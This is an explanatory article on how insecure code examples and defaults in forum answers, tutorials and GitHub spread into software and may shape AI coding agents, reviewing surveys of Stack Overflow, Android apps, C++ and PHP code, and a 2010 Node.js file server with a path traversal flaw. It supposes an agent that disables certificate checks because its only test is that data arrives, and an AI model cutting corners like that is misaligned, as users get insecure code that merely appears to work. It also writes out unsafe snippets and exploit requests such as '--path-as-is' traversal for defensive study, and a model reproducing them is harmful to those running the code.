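# How insecure examples and defaults in public technical text shape what AI agents do

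## What insecure-by-default advice is and how it reaches an agent

Insecure-by-default advice is published code, commands or settings that leave a system open to attack if someone uses them as shown, even though the author meant no harm. Programmers find it in forum answers, tutorials and vendors' installation guides. Much of it works in the sense that the program runs. Language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, learn from the same public pages, and some now also open them while doing programming work. Whether the unsafe advice then appears in what they write and run depends on several steps.

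### A certificate error and a one-line fix

A Python programmer writes a script that uses Requests, a popular library, to fetch data from a company's server over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. The script fails with an error containing "certificate verify failed". The programmer searches for that phrase and finds forum advice to add `verify=False` to the request. The programmer adds it, and the script fetches the data.

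The error came from a check on the server's identity. When a program opens an HTTPS connection, the server sends it a certificate. MITRE's *CWE-295*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a certificate as a token that ties an identity to a cryptographic key. A certification authority, an organisation that confirms such ties, normally signs the certificate. The program checks that the signature leads back to an authority on its trusted list, that the certificate has not expired, and that the name on it belongs to the server it meant to reach. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, describes this last check as matching the identity the server presents against the "reference identity" the client already holds. According to Requests' *Advanced Usage*, the library's official guide, verification is on by default and a failure raises an error.

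With `verify=False`, Requests accepts any certificate, including one that has expired or has the wrong hostname. The server hasn't changed, but the error disappears because the program no longer runs the check that produced it.

An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi router between the script and the server can answer the connection with a home-made certificate, which the script accepts. The attacker then decrypts what the script sends and passes messages to and from the real server over a second connection. The script still gets its data, so the programmer notices nothing, but the attacker can read any password or access key in the request and can alter the reply. Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the script no longer checks who holds the key at the other end. MITRE lists a real case in which a router's update procedure called the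 download tool curl with the option `-k`, which also turns off certificate checks. An attacker could have used this flaw to install malicious firmware.

A safer repair is to give Requests the path to a file of trusted certificates, either in the request itself or through a setting named `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`. This takes longer and doesn't always work. In a 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *SSL: certificate_verify_failed*, several people hit the error on company laptops behind Zscaler, a service that inspects employees' web traffic. One of them added Zscaler's certificate to the trusted list and pointed the setting at that list, which they said took three hours. Another posted a one-line edit to OpenAI's own Python library, `s.verify = False`, and admitted that it wasn't particularly secure. A later poster made the same edit after trying three certificate repairs without success, and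 reported that it gave a lot of warnings but worked.

Most readers of a technical answer can judge only whether it makes their error go away. The lost protection has no visible effect unless someone attacks. An unsafe answer can therefore get thanks and votes as easily as a safe one, and more easily if it is shorter or works on more machines. In the Zscaler case, the certificate check had correctly detected a third party between the laptop and OpenAI. With the check off, the script would connect through a thief's router just as it does through the employer's inspection service.

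Warnings help less than one might hope. On another site, in a thread called *SSL: CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED error connecting to SignalR*, the first person to reply advised a programmer to set `session.verify = False`. The program then printed a warning that strongly recommended adding verification, but still failed, apparently because a different package was making its own connection. The next reply included a command that silences such warnings.

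### Snippets, weaknesses and defaults

A line such as `verify=False` is a snippet, a short piece of example code that an author offers for reuse. The fault it introduces belongs to a vulnerability class, meaning a numbered category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE maintains the CWE, which is the standard list of software weaknesses. `verify=False` falls under CWE-295, improper certificate validation. Another class is CWE-22, path traversal, where an attacker manipulates a file name to reach files outside the intended folder. Researchers can use these numbers to compare faults across programming languages and products.

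Researchers mostly find such faults in bulk through static analysis, which checks code for known weaknesses without running it. For example, the widely used tool CodeQL has a rule called *Request without certificate validation*, which flags calls to Requests that turn verification off and files them under CWE-295. The rule has a precision rating of only "medium", and its guidance is never to use `verify=False`. The Requests documentation says the option may be useful in local development or testing, so a rule that flags every use will also flag test scripts that put nobody at risk. Static analysis also misses real faults. MITRE rates automated checks of source code as giving partial coverage of this weakness, and gives its high rating to manual review and to tools that attempt the man-in-the-middle attack itself. A count of flagged snippets is therefore an estimate that may be too high or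 too low.

In the `verify=False` example, the library was safe until the programmer changed it. Many products instead ship with a permissive default, a setting that grants wide access unless the user changes it. For example, a database may start without a password. Developers often make a product as open and easy to use as possible out of the box, assuming that an administrator can or should tighten it later (MITRE's *CWE-1188*, the entry for insecure defaults), but some administrators leave the defaults in place.

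Python itself had an insecure default until late 2014. Its built-in tools for fetching web pages encrypted HTTPS connections but did not check certificates, so an ordinary request could be open to interception. Gaynor (2014), in *PEP 476*, the proposal that reversed the default, reported that many Python users were shocked to learn this, and gave eleven references to security flaws in applications whose developers had missed it. Gaynor answered the objection that the change would break working programs by arguing that their connections were already failing silently, since anyone who types "HTTPS" expects the check. The proposal did not extend to other protocols such as email delivery, where incorrect certificates were far more common and strict checking would have broken much more.

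After the change, the same line of code was unsafe in an old version of Python and safe in a new one, without any edit to the tutorials that contained it. The proposal also included a snippet for restoring the old behaviour on a single connection, and another for restoring it everywhere, which Gaynor strongly discouraged. Careful official documents therefore contain unsafe code too, and a reader who copies it can easily leave out the warning next to it.

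### Three routes to an agent's action

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. An agent in the programmer's place runs the script, gets the certificate error, tries a change and runs the script again. If its only test of success is that the data arrives, `verify=False` passes, just as it did for the person on the forum. The agent could have arrived at that line, or another unsafe result, in three ways.

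One route begins in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict large amounts of public text and code. If certificate errors in that text are often followed by `verify=False`, the model becomes more likely to write that line when it encounters such an error. It can do this without looking anything up, and the behavior may not trace back to any single page. Later stages of training can weaken or strengthen this tendency.

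An agent may instead read the pattern during the task. A model's context is the text it has available as it works, including the user's request and any files and web pages it has opened. Retrieval means finding outside text during a task and adding it to the context, such as when an agent searches for an error message and opens a forum thread. The project itself can also contain unsafe examples. If it already has five requests with `verify=False`, the agent may write the sixth to match. Some users add a security hint to their request, which is a general sentence asking the model to follow security best practice.

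Finally, the agent may leave a product's unsafe default unchanged. For example, when asked to set up a database, it may run the installation command, confirm that the database responds and report that it has finished. Searching its code for unsafe snippets would not reveal the problem, because the agent's mistake was failing to change the default.

The routes can overlap. An installation guide that leaves a permissive default in place may have been in the pretraining data and may also be open in the agent's context, and the product it describes would have the same default without the guide. To separate the routes, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and change one thing, such as the page the agent reads. The distinction matters because each route has to be fixed by different people. Model developers choose the training data, whoever runs the agent can control what it reads, and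 only the vendor can change the default for everyone. When Python reversed its default in 2014, the change protected users of many programs whose developers had never heard of the problem, once Python was upgraded.

### Careless advice and planted instructions

Insecure-by-default advice is written by people trying to help, unlike text planted by an attacker. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions, for example in a web page, hoping that an agent will obey them and, say, send private files to an outside address. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes material so that a model trained on it will misbehave. In both cases, a defender can look for signs of the attacker's goal, such as a command addressed to the agent or an unfamiliar destination for the data.

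Careless advice gives a defender much less to look for than planted text does. `verify=False` is a documented option of a respected library, and it does what the person asking wanted. The person who eventually exploits it may have no connection to the person who wrote it. An attacker could also post the same line on purpose, and nobody could tell from the line alone. The author's intent matters mainly because it affects where to expect such text. Attackers choose where to plant theirs, while careless advice appears wherever people were in a hurry to get something working.

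### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A claim that insecure advice is "common" can mean at least four things: that a large share of published text is insecure, that people often read that text, that readers often reuse it, or that an attacker could often exploit the result.

Reuse is close to what researchers call propagation, in which an insecure pattern reappears in new code because the author, human or model, followed an earlier example. That causal link is hard to establish, since two programmers can each find `verify=False` in the manual and use it independently.

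Whether a weakness can be exploited also depends on the circumstances. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability "under certain circumstances". One definition of a vulnerability that NIST, the American standards agency, has collected is a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to cause harm. A script that skips certificate checks while talking to a server on the same laptop has the weakness, but an attacker on the network has nothing to intercept. If the same script connects to a bank over a hotel's Wi-Fi, an attacker on that network could exploit the weakness.

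The figures below are invented and only illustrate how much the four quantities can differ. Each row describes 1,000 hypothetical web pages on one topic and 10,000 visits to them.

| Invented case | Insecure pages (of 1,000) | Visits to insecure pages (of 10,000) | Copies made | Exploitable copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many bad pages that few people open | 500 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| A few bad pages, one of them the top search result | 10 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
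| Bad pages that people open but seldom copy | 500 | 6,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Bad code that people copy mostly into local tests | 500 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 30 |

The topic with by far the smallest share of bad pages leads to the most exploitable copies, thirty times as many as the topic in the first row, where half the pages are bad. The last two rows both end at 30, although readers made fifty times as many copies in one as in the other. Someone who measured only one column could rank these topics in the wrong order.

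Even the first column depends on what one counts. A text search for `verify=False` would match both the official manual and the CodeQL page, which labels the call "UNSAFE" to warn readers against using it.

For agents, the second column measures something different for each route. In pretraining, "reading" is the number of times a page and its copies pass through training, which depends on how the developer filters the data and removes duplicates. During a task, it depends on what the search tool returns and which results the agent opens, so a single well-placed page can have more influence than hundreds of obscure ones. With an unchanged default, there may be no page to read, so installations should be counted instead.

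## Surveys of Stack Overflow and tutorials, and of the copies in finished software

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them, often with a code snippet. It opened in 2008 and had about 60 million posts by the time Jallow and Bugiel (2025) reviewed the research on it in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*. They found 42 studies of insecure or faulty snippets from the site. Its owner releases the whole archive every quarter, so researchers can count the unsafe answers there, which they can't do for the web as a whole.

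The larger studies follow similar steps. Researchers download the posts, pick out security-related snippets, and label each one secure or insecure. They label the snippets by hand, with static analysis, or with a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have already labelled. Some teams then search finished software for code that matches the insecure snippets. Errors can enter at every step, and the results of the last step are the hardest to interpret.

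### Android apps and an empty certificate check

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, carried out all of these steps for Android. They started from a March 2016 copy of Stack Overflow with 818,572 Android questions and 1,165,350 answers. They used a program to select the snippets that call known security libraries, such as libraries for encryption or HTTPS connections. This left 3,834 distinct snippets, about two-thirds of them from questions.

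Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets from answers, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They were lenient, counting a snippet as secure if it broke with best practice but wasn't easy to exploit, or if its safety depended on a value the developer would fill in later. They still marked 420 as insecure. The team then trained a classifier on these labels, using only the words and symbols in each snippet and how often they appear. It doesn't analyse what the code does. In the best of five test rounds, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. Across the full set of 3,834 snippets, the team classed 1,161 (30.28%) as insecure.

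Finding copies was harder because apps reach users in compiled form, without the source code. The researchers converted snippets and apps into graphs that show how data passes between instructions. They counted a match when the graphs were at least 91% similar and the app contained every constant and every security-related method name in the snippet. The constants matter because programmers often write the name of a cipher, or a secret key, directly into the code.

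The team searched 1,305,820 free apps and found security-related snippets in 200,672 of them (15.4%). Of these apps, 97.9% had at least one insecure snippet. This means 196,403 apps, about 15% of all those searched, contained insecure code that also appeared on Stack Overflow.

Insecure snippets made up 30% of the snippets but appeared in 98% of the matching apps, largely because one of them was so widespread. It appeared in 180,388 apps, or 90% of those with a match, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. The 30% figure counts each snippet once, however many apps contain it, whereas the 98% figure includes every app with at least one insecure snippet, whatever else the app contains.

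The 97.9% also depends on what the researchers left out. Nearly 500,000 apps matched snippets that passed the first filter but that the researchers later found had nothing to do with security. The total of 200,672 must exclude most of these apps. Including them would lower the insecure share to between 28% and 39%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of security code, but it means that 97.9% is not the share of all copied code that is insecure.

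The snippet in 180,388 apps turns off certificate checking, as `verify=False` does in Python. It replaces the TrustManager, the Android component that checks a server's certificate, with one whose methods are empty, so the app accepts every certificate. Largely because of this snippet, 183,268 apps had insecure code for encrypted connections, while only 441 had a secure snippet for the same purpose.

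The results for other topics were quite different. For hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint, 4,012 apps had a secure snippet and 14 had an insecure one. For encryption with a shared key, 19,452 had a secure snippet and 21,239 an insecure one. The most common flaw in that group, found in 18,000 apps, was using the standard cipher AES in ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical output, so patterns in the data remain visible. Some of the answers had specified only "AES", and the library then selects ECB by default. Fischer and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these answers didn't know this.

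### Whether a match shows copying

The empty TrustManager also shows that a match does not prove copying. An empty method has no data flow and no constants, so the graph comparison had nothing to compare. The researchers instead looked for empty methods with the three names that Java requires in any TrustManager. An empty TrustManager written by a developer who had never visited Stack Overflow would therefore match too, as would one in a software library that many developers build into their apps. The match is strong evidence that 180,388 apps contained code that accepts any certificate, but weak evidence of where the code came from. Without this snippet, the share of apps with insecure matches falls from about 15% to 3.4%.

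Most of the matches were also to code in questions. Of the apps with a match, 198,347 contained a snippet from a question and 40,786 contained one from an answer. People who ask for help usually post code they already have, which they may have taken from a tutorial or an older project. An app could therefore match a question because both took the code from the same earlier source.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that both the Stack Overflow snippets and the matching app code might have come from a third site. They thought this unlikely, because Stack Overflow was the most popular site of its kind and because snippets with more views turned up in more apps. Among insecure answers, the quarter that appeared in the most apps averaged 11,915 views, and the quarter that appeared in the fewest averaged 7,805. But a common programming problem would also bring more visitors to a post and lead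 more developers to write the same solution independently, so the correlation doesn't prove that the app code came from Stack Overflow.

People also copy code in the other direction, from finished software to Stack Overflow. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) describes an answer with code from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. Hadoop's developers later changed their version, but the answer kept the old one. The old version has a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events. If another program contained the same lines, its author might have copied them from either Hadoop or Stack Overflow.

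### C++ files that name their source

Some programmers credit a Stack Overflow answer by pasting its address into their code. Such a link is better evidence of the code's origin than similarity. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) used these links to study C++, a language common in large systems and small devices. It found 1,770 C++ answers whose addresses appeared in source files on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

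The team extracted 72,483 C++ snippets from these answers. Only 2,056 were distinct, because the database stores a snippet again each time someone edits any part of the post. Three reviewers trained in C++ security read all the distinct snippets and set aside 498 as possibly vulnerable. A second round left 99, in 69 answers. The work took 868 hours, but the judgments were less certain than that effort suggests. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so a larger group went through the cases and decided by majority vote.

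One vulnerable answer, which the asker accepted and which has more than 174,000 views, shows how to generate a random string. The function uses an obsolete random number generator and never gives it a fresh starting value, so its output is predictable. It also writes one character beyond the requested length, which can corrupt adjacent memory. The function would seem fine for generating a placeholder file name, but if someone used it to create passwords, an attacker might be able to guess them.

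Verdi and colleagues counted 2,859 links from GitHub files to the 69 answers. The paper's abstract gives this as the number of GitHub projects that reused the 99 snippets, but a programmer may link to an answer without copying the flawed lines. To check, they searched the files for short sequences of text typical of each flaw and found 287 probable copies. Somebody had corrected the flaw in 34 of these files, and the other 253 were still vulnerable. These numbers are approximate because the search was about 79% accurate on a sample of 296 files.

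The share of files with a link that also had the flaw varied widely. The search confirmed a loop that may never end in only 4 of the 1,539 files with a link, and a failure to handle special characters in input in 141 of 151. Counting links would therefore greatly exaggerate the spread of some flaws. But the method misses programmers who copied without credit, as about half said they did in an earlier survey that the paper cites.

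The team sent developers 174 notices about flaws and got 15 replies. None disputed the flaw, but only two developers said they had fixed it. Eight chose to keep the code, arguing that nobody could reach it from the internet. They may have been right in some cases, but the same code can later end up in a program that is reachable from the internet.

### PHP tutorials

Tutorials have no public archive like Stack Overflow's. For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) searched for them as a learner might. They typed six phrases into Google, such as "php search form" (PHP is a language for building websites), and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six had SQL injection vulnerabilities, which let an attacker type database commands into a form and have the site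 run them. Three had cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. The sample is small, but a beginner would see these pages first.

The researchers then asked whether an attacker could use flawed tutorials to find flawed websites. They turned the tutorial code into templates that ignored variable names and the wording of text but preserved the order of operations and the flow of data. Copied code would therefore still match even if a programmer had renamed everything in it. The researchers searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub and found 820 similar passages, in which they identified 117 vulnerabilities by manual review.

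Only 8 of the 117 vulnerabilities that Unruh and colleagues found were replicas of tutorial code, all from a single SQL tutorial and all in little-known projects. Many of the rest may have come from programmers who made the same mistake independently. For example, a template for SQL injection also matched code that had the same structure as the tutorial but opened whatever file the visitor named, which is path traversal. The search could also miss real copies, since one extra line in the middle of a passage prevented a match. Unruh and colleagues call the link between tutorials and vulnerabilities "substantial, if not causal", which fits the eight replicas well but is too strong for the others.

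The flaws were mostly in obscure projects. Of the 117 flaws, 80 were in projects with at most three GitHub stars, and 2 were in the most popular group. The more popular projects commonly used newer database tools that prevent the classic form of SQL injection.

### Why the rates run from under 1% to about 30%

In *Snakes in Paradise?* (2019), Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz surveyed Stack Overflow answers about Python. They collected all 44,966 answers to questions cited in Python files on GitHub. These answers contained 529,054 blocks of code. A program searched each block for text associated with six insecure practices, such as weak ciphers and code injection, in which a program runs outside text as if it were its own code. The search flagged 3,685 blocks, according to *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024).

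That is 0.7% of the blocks. The same code made 7.1% of the answers insecure, because one flagged block is enough and the answers averaged nearly twelve blocks each. A question can have several answers, so the share of questions with at least one insecure answer was higher, at 18.1%.

At the high end, *Share, But Be Aware* (2019) found "security smells" in about 31% of 5,822 Python Gists, which are short files that people share through GitHub. The 13 smells it covered are patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a password written into the code.

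| Study | Unit counted | Insecure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Blocks of Python code in answers | 3,685 of 529,054 | 0.7% |
| Verdi and colleagues | Distinct C++ snippets from answers that GitHub files link to | 99 of 2,056 | 4.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Python answers | | 7.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Python questions with any insecure answer | | 18.1% |
| Unruh and colleagues | Top search results for PHP tutorials | 9 of 30 | 30% |
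| Fischer and colleagues | Distinct Android snippets that call security libraries | 1,161 of 3,834 | 30.3% |
| *Share, But Be Aware* | Python Gists | 1,817 of 5,822 | 31.2% |

The 99 vulnerable C++ snippets are distinct, but the 72,483 snippets in the paper's abstract include all the duplicates. Dividing 99 by 72,483 therefore wrongly gives 0.14% instead of 4.8%.

The choice of topic makes an even larger difference. Fischer and colleagues kept only code that calls security libraries, where a mistake is likely to be a security mistake. Their archive held about 1.3 million Android posts containing code, so the 1,161 insecure snippets come to roughly one for every 1,100 posts, or less than 0.1%. The 30% figure is more relevant to a programmer who needs to encrypt something, and the lower figure to one with an arbitrary question about Android.

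Researchers also disagree about what counts as insecure. The Android reviewers did not count doubtful cases as insecure. In the C++ study, the most frequent category was "bad coding practices", which the paper describes as signs of careless development, not vulnerabilities in their own right. The study also counted a function that runs any system command it receives. That function is dangerous only if an attacker can influence the command, and a snippet seldom shows where its input will come from. Every match in a text search like the one for Python has the same problem. Acar and colleagues counted secure code instead, and found in a laboratory study that only 17% of the Stack Overflow threads that programmers opened contained secure snippets.

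No single percentage can therefore describe how common insecure advice is. In all the surveys, though, code written for security purposes had a high rate of flaws, and programmers looking for help with it would often come across unsafe examples.

### Votes, acceptance and warnings

Stack Overflow's users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Neither is a good indicator of whether an answer is secure. In the Android data, secure answers had an average score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4. The insecure answers had nearly twice as many views on average, 8,117 against 4,341.

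Warnings from other users did not stop unsafe code from spreading either. Insecure answers with a security warning had an average score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without one. Snippets with warnings, including the empty TrustManager, also turned up in more apps. The warnings probably didn't cause this, since an answer with more readers gets more votes, is copied more often and is more likely to have its flaw noticed.

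Acceptance is no more reliable as a sign that an answer is secure. Rahman and colleagues found at least one insecure block in 9.8% of accepted answers, compared with 7.1% of all answers. Accepted answers may be longer, which would give the search more to flag, but there is no sign that they are safer. Answerers' reputation scores had no relation to insecure code. In Java, *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2017) identifies accepted answers that skip certificate validation, use the outdated hash function MD5, or switch off a default protection against forged web requests.

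Hong and colleagues compared answers about C, C++ and Android, and found insecure code in 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others. When Jallow and Bugiel ran the same detector on newer data, accepted answers had the higher rate, 7.72% against 6.61%. But they also checked a sample by hand, and only 11% of the posts the detector had flagged were insecure. Both of the newer rates therefore consist mostly of false alarms, and the difference between them is weak evidence that accepted answers are less secure.

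For an agent or a search tool, ranking answers by score or acceptance would therefore do little to filter out unsafe ones.

### Copies that stay behind when an answer changes

Stack Overflow users can edit an answer after someone points out a flaw, but the edit doesn't reach programs that already contain the old version. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues compared successive versions of 1.5 million snippets with the histories of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. In 2,109 of the projects (about 18%), they found code that matched a snippet version users had since replaced.

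Most edits don't repair security flaws. The researchers could confirm that a later edit fixed a vulnerability in only 26 of the 2,405 outdated versions in these projects. The old code remained in only 43 projects, but other developers had made an average of 1,085 copies of each project to build on, and those copies may contain the flaw too. The study skipped snippets of fewer than ten lines, so it could not have detected a one-line workaround such as `verify=False`.

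In one case, a Stack Overflow answer from 2009 showed how to process XML, a common format for structured data, in Java. The code had a flaw that could let an attacker read confidential files or send requests from inside the server's network. A developer added the code to Apache Lucene-Solr, a popular search engine, in January 2012. Nobody mentioned the flaw on Stack Overflow until about nine years later. A corrected version appeared there in March 2021, but the researchers still found the old version in the project afterwards.

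On average, 1,060 days passed between an insecure snippet entering a project and the first warning on Stack Overflow, and the fix took another 296 days. Jallow and colleagues therefore argue that a tool that checks code only when it is copied is not enough, and that developers also need later alerts.

Many flawed answers never get corrected. Jallow and Bugiel traced 2,370 of the snippets from the 2017 Android study, including 687 the original team had classed as insecure. By September 2023, more than seven years after that team collected its data, users had made nine of those 687 secure. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people have the expertise to spot and fix mistakes in encryption code.

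### What the decline of Stack Overflow changes

Most of these surveys used data from 2016 to 2018. Jallow and Bugiel repeated several of them with an archive that ran to June 2022, and the results changed in different directions. The share of Python questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, and the insecure share of accepted answers fell from 9.8% to 2.2%.

This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the number of snippets with code injection more than doubled over the same period, from 2,319 to 5,734, while the total number of snippets in the sample fell by more than half. Adding up the categories that Jallow and Bugiel report gives about 6,500 flagged snippets, or up to 2.7% of the total, compared with 0.7% in the original study. There were therefore more insecure Python snippets, concentrated in fewer questions.

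Among C and C++ snippets of at least five lines, the share with a detected weakness rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the static analysis tool and a different method of removing text that wasn't C or C++, so those differences may explain some of the increase.

The number of new Java and JavaScript snippets on Stack Overflow peaked between 2013 and 2018 and has declined since, while the number in C and C++ has stayed fairly steady at a lower level. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that people may now take simple questions to AI tools. That can't explain why the decline began, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. ChatGPT could have sped up the decline, but the archive ends in June 2022, so it can't show by how much.

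Programmers use Stack Overflow less than they once did, so old surveys are a poor guide to what they read in 2026. Fewer programmers copy from the site directly, and they post fewer new unsafe answers. But fewer readers are also there to notice flaws in old answers. When the site was busy, a warning typically took almost three years to appear, so the remaining mistakes may now stay uncorrected for even longer.

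Despite the decline, the old answers remain in the public archive, where search tools can find them and model developers can use them for pretraining. The copies in finished software also remain until someone replaces them. The surveys from 2016 to 2022 are still informative because they describe text that a model trained on this material may have seen. Some unsafe examples are older than most of the answers in these surveys and have spread well beyond any one site. One is a small file server from 2010 for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript outside the browser.

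## One unsafe web server example, followed from 2010 into AI models

In 2010 the GitHub user ryanflorence posted *Node.JS static file web server*, a Gist of a few dozen lines. It serves the files in a folder over the web, and its description recommends it for starting servers "in any directory". It has a path traversal flaw (CWE-22), which lets a visitor read files outside that folder. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) traced this vulnerable pattern through tutorials, Stack Overflow and GitHub, then tested whether chatbots wrote it too. They ran the programs and attacked them, whereas the surveys of copied snippets mostly judged code by reading or scanning it.

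### How a request gets out of the folder

Three lines do most of the work. In simplified form they are:

```js
const requested = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), requested);
response.end(fs.readFileSync(filename));
```

The first line takes the path from the address the visitor asked for. The second joins it to the folder the program is running in, and the third reads the file at the resulting path and sends it. If the program runs in `/home/myapp` and the visitor asks for `/photo.jpg`, the server sends `/home/myapp/photo.jpg`.

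In a file path, `..` means "one folder up". The join function combines the two paths, then resolves every `..` in the result. A request for `/../../etc/passwd` becomes `/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd`. Two steps up from `myapp` is the top of the file system, so the server opens `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's user accounts. The attacker doesn't need to know how deep the folder is, because extra `..` steps at the top have no effect. On Linux, the attacker can also request `/proc/self/environ`, which holds the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Many versions of the server also load a whole file into memory before sending it, so a request for `/dev/urandom`, which supplies endless random data, can crash them.

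A safe server joins the requested path to its folder's path and then checks the result. MDN's *Node.js server without a framework*, a tutorial on Mozilla's site for web developers, serves files only from a subfolder called `static`. If the joined path doesn't start with that subfolder's path, the visitor gets an error. The tutorial's server also sends files in pieces, so a large file can't fill the memory.

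Comparing only the first characters leaves a smaller gap, though. Miggo's *CVE-2023-26111*, an entry about a flaw in a package called node-static, explains that such a check also accepts a neighbouring folder whose name begins the same way. MDN's check has this gap too, since `/home/myapp/static-private/keys.txt` does start with `/home/myapp/static`. Including the slash after the folder name closes it:

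```js
const root = path.join(process.cwd(), "static");
const filename = path.join(root, requested);
if (!filename.startsWith(root + path.sep)) return notFound(response);
```

### From the Gist to Mozilla, Stack Overflow and courses

The Gist collected 543 stars and 204 forks (copies made through GitHub), unusually many for a Gist. In 2015 the same pattern appeared in a community-written document on Mozilla's developer site, where it stayed until someone fixed it in 2022. In late 2015 a user also put the unsafe version in a Stack Overflow answer, and several later edits didn't fix it. That question has more than 758,000 views. In 2016 the pattern appeared under a second Stack Overflow question, which has over 88,000 views. It also appeared in several Node.js courses. The maintainer of one, a web development course at a leading American university, confirmed the flaw and corrected the newer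 material.

Akhoundali and colleagues reconstructed most of this history from dates and similar code, so some of its links are uncertain. A few copies name their source. For example, two comment lines at the top of a later Gist, t-bltg's *Node.JS static file web server*, give the addresses of a Stack Overflow answer and the 2010 original.

Among the GitHub projects that the team successfully attacked, the number that added the vulnerable code each year rose until 2017 and again from 2019. A popular free course released in 2019 might explain the second rise, but Akhoundali and colleagues say this needs more evidence. GitHub was also growing throughout the period.

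### Why the warnings failed

A commenter on the Gist called the code vulnerable in 2012. Another did the same in 2014, but a third person then tested the code and declared it safe. In 2018 a user posted the exact kind of request that would exploit the flaw. Someone replied in March 2020 that this user must not be familiar with how `path.join` works. On Stack Overflow, a developer who suspected the flaw couldn't reproduce it, and the code kept its reputation as safe.

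The people who tested the code were probably misled by their tools. Browsers tidy an address before sending it, and so does curl by default. They resolve each `..` themselves, so the dangerous part never reaches the server. Suppose a tester types `http://localhost:8888/../../etc/passwd` while the server is running in `/home/myapp`:

| Tool | Path the server receives | File the server looks for |
|---|---|---|
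| Browser, or curl with its usual settings | `/etc/passwd` | `/home/myapp/etc/passwd` |
| curl with `--path-as-is` | `/../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` |

In the first case there is no such file, so the server answers "404 Not Found" and appears to have blocked the attack. An attacker would use a tool that sends the path unchanged. Akhoundali eventually posted a working command with `--path-as-is` under the Gist, adding that this was "15 years late to the party". A coding agent testing its own server with plain curl would get the same misleading 404.

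Hubwiz's *Is this method of static file serving safe in node.js*, a copy of a Stack Overflow question, shows a programmer who tried the attack, saw that the browser was removing the `..`, and correctly suspected that someone else could still get through. The answer confirmed that the code wasn't safe and recommended checking the resolved path. Correct advice was also public, but it wasn't attached to the copies of the example that most people were reading.

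Meanwhile, commenters on the Gist quickly fixed a visible fault. Newer versions of Node.js had moved `path.exists` to `fs.exists`, which broke the code, and one person after another posted the correction. In 2016 one of them announced a fix of "the whole code", which used the new function name but kept the same unsafe join.

### From 40,546 projects to 63 repairs

To find out how far the pattern had spread, the team searched GitHub for files containing five terms typical of it, such as `http.createServer`. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the team's program repeatedly narrowed its search by adding words from files it had already found. It then passed the files to Semgrep, a static analysis tool, and tried to run each flagged file in a container, an isolated environment on the researchers' own server.

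To attack the server, the program placed a text file with random contents at the top of the container's file system and requested it using a series of `..` steps. If the server returned those contents, that confirmed the flaw.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Projects found by the search | 40,546 |
| Distinct files in them | 41,870 |
| Files flagged by static analysis | 8,397 |
| Flagged files that the program could run | 4,489 |
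| Files it attacked successfully | 1,756 |
| Projects repaired after a report | 63 |

The attack succeeded on 39% of the flagged files that ran. Many of the other 2,733 were presumably false alarms, so a count based on static analysis alone could have been far too high. The paper usually describes the 1,756 vulnerable files as projects, although it also mentions 36 projects with two vulnerable files each.

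The true number of vulnerable projects is almost certainly higher, because most stages could lose real cases. The workaround for GitHub's limit on results was incomplete. Semgrep may have marked some unsafe files as safe, although a manual check of about 30 popular files found no such mistakes. The largest known loss came from the 3,908 flagged files that the program couldn't run. When the researchers ran the 30 most popular of these by hand, nine were vulnerable. The same rate among all 3,908 would add nearly 1,200 cases, but popular projects may not be typical of the rest. The count also leaves out most forks, and the most popular vulnerable project alone had more than 5,200.

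A successful attack in a container doesn't mean anyone has put the program on the internet. The paper also gives the flaws a median severity of 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale, which seems too high under the scale's own rules. A flaw that lets an outsider both read a server's files and crash it scores 9.1, but one that only lets them read files scores 7.5. The crash test worked on 484 of the 1,756.

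When the researchers simply asked chatbots to fix the flaw, the results often changed unrelated code, and some introduced new weaknesses. So they told GPT-4 to add a specific check that rejects any request containing two dots, and tested every patch automatically. This produced 1,600 patches that worked on the researchers' own copies of the projects. Maintainers had fixed the public code in 63 projects, although Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) reports that around 1,600 "have already been patched".

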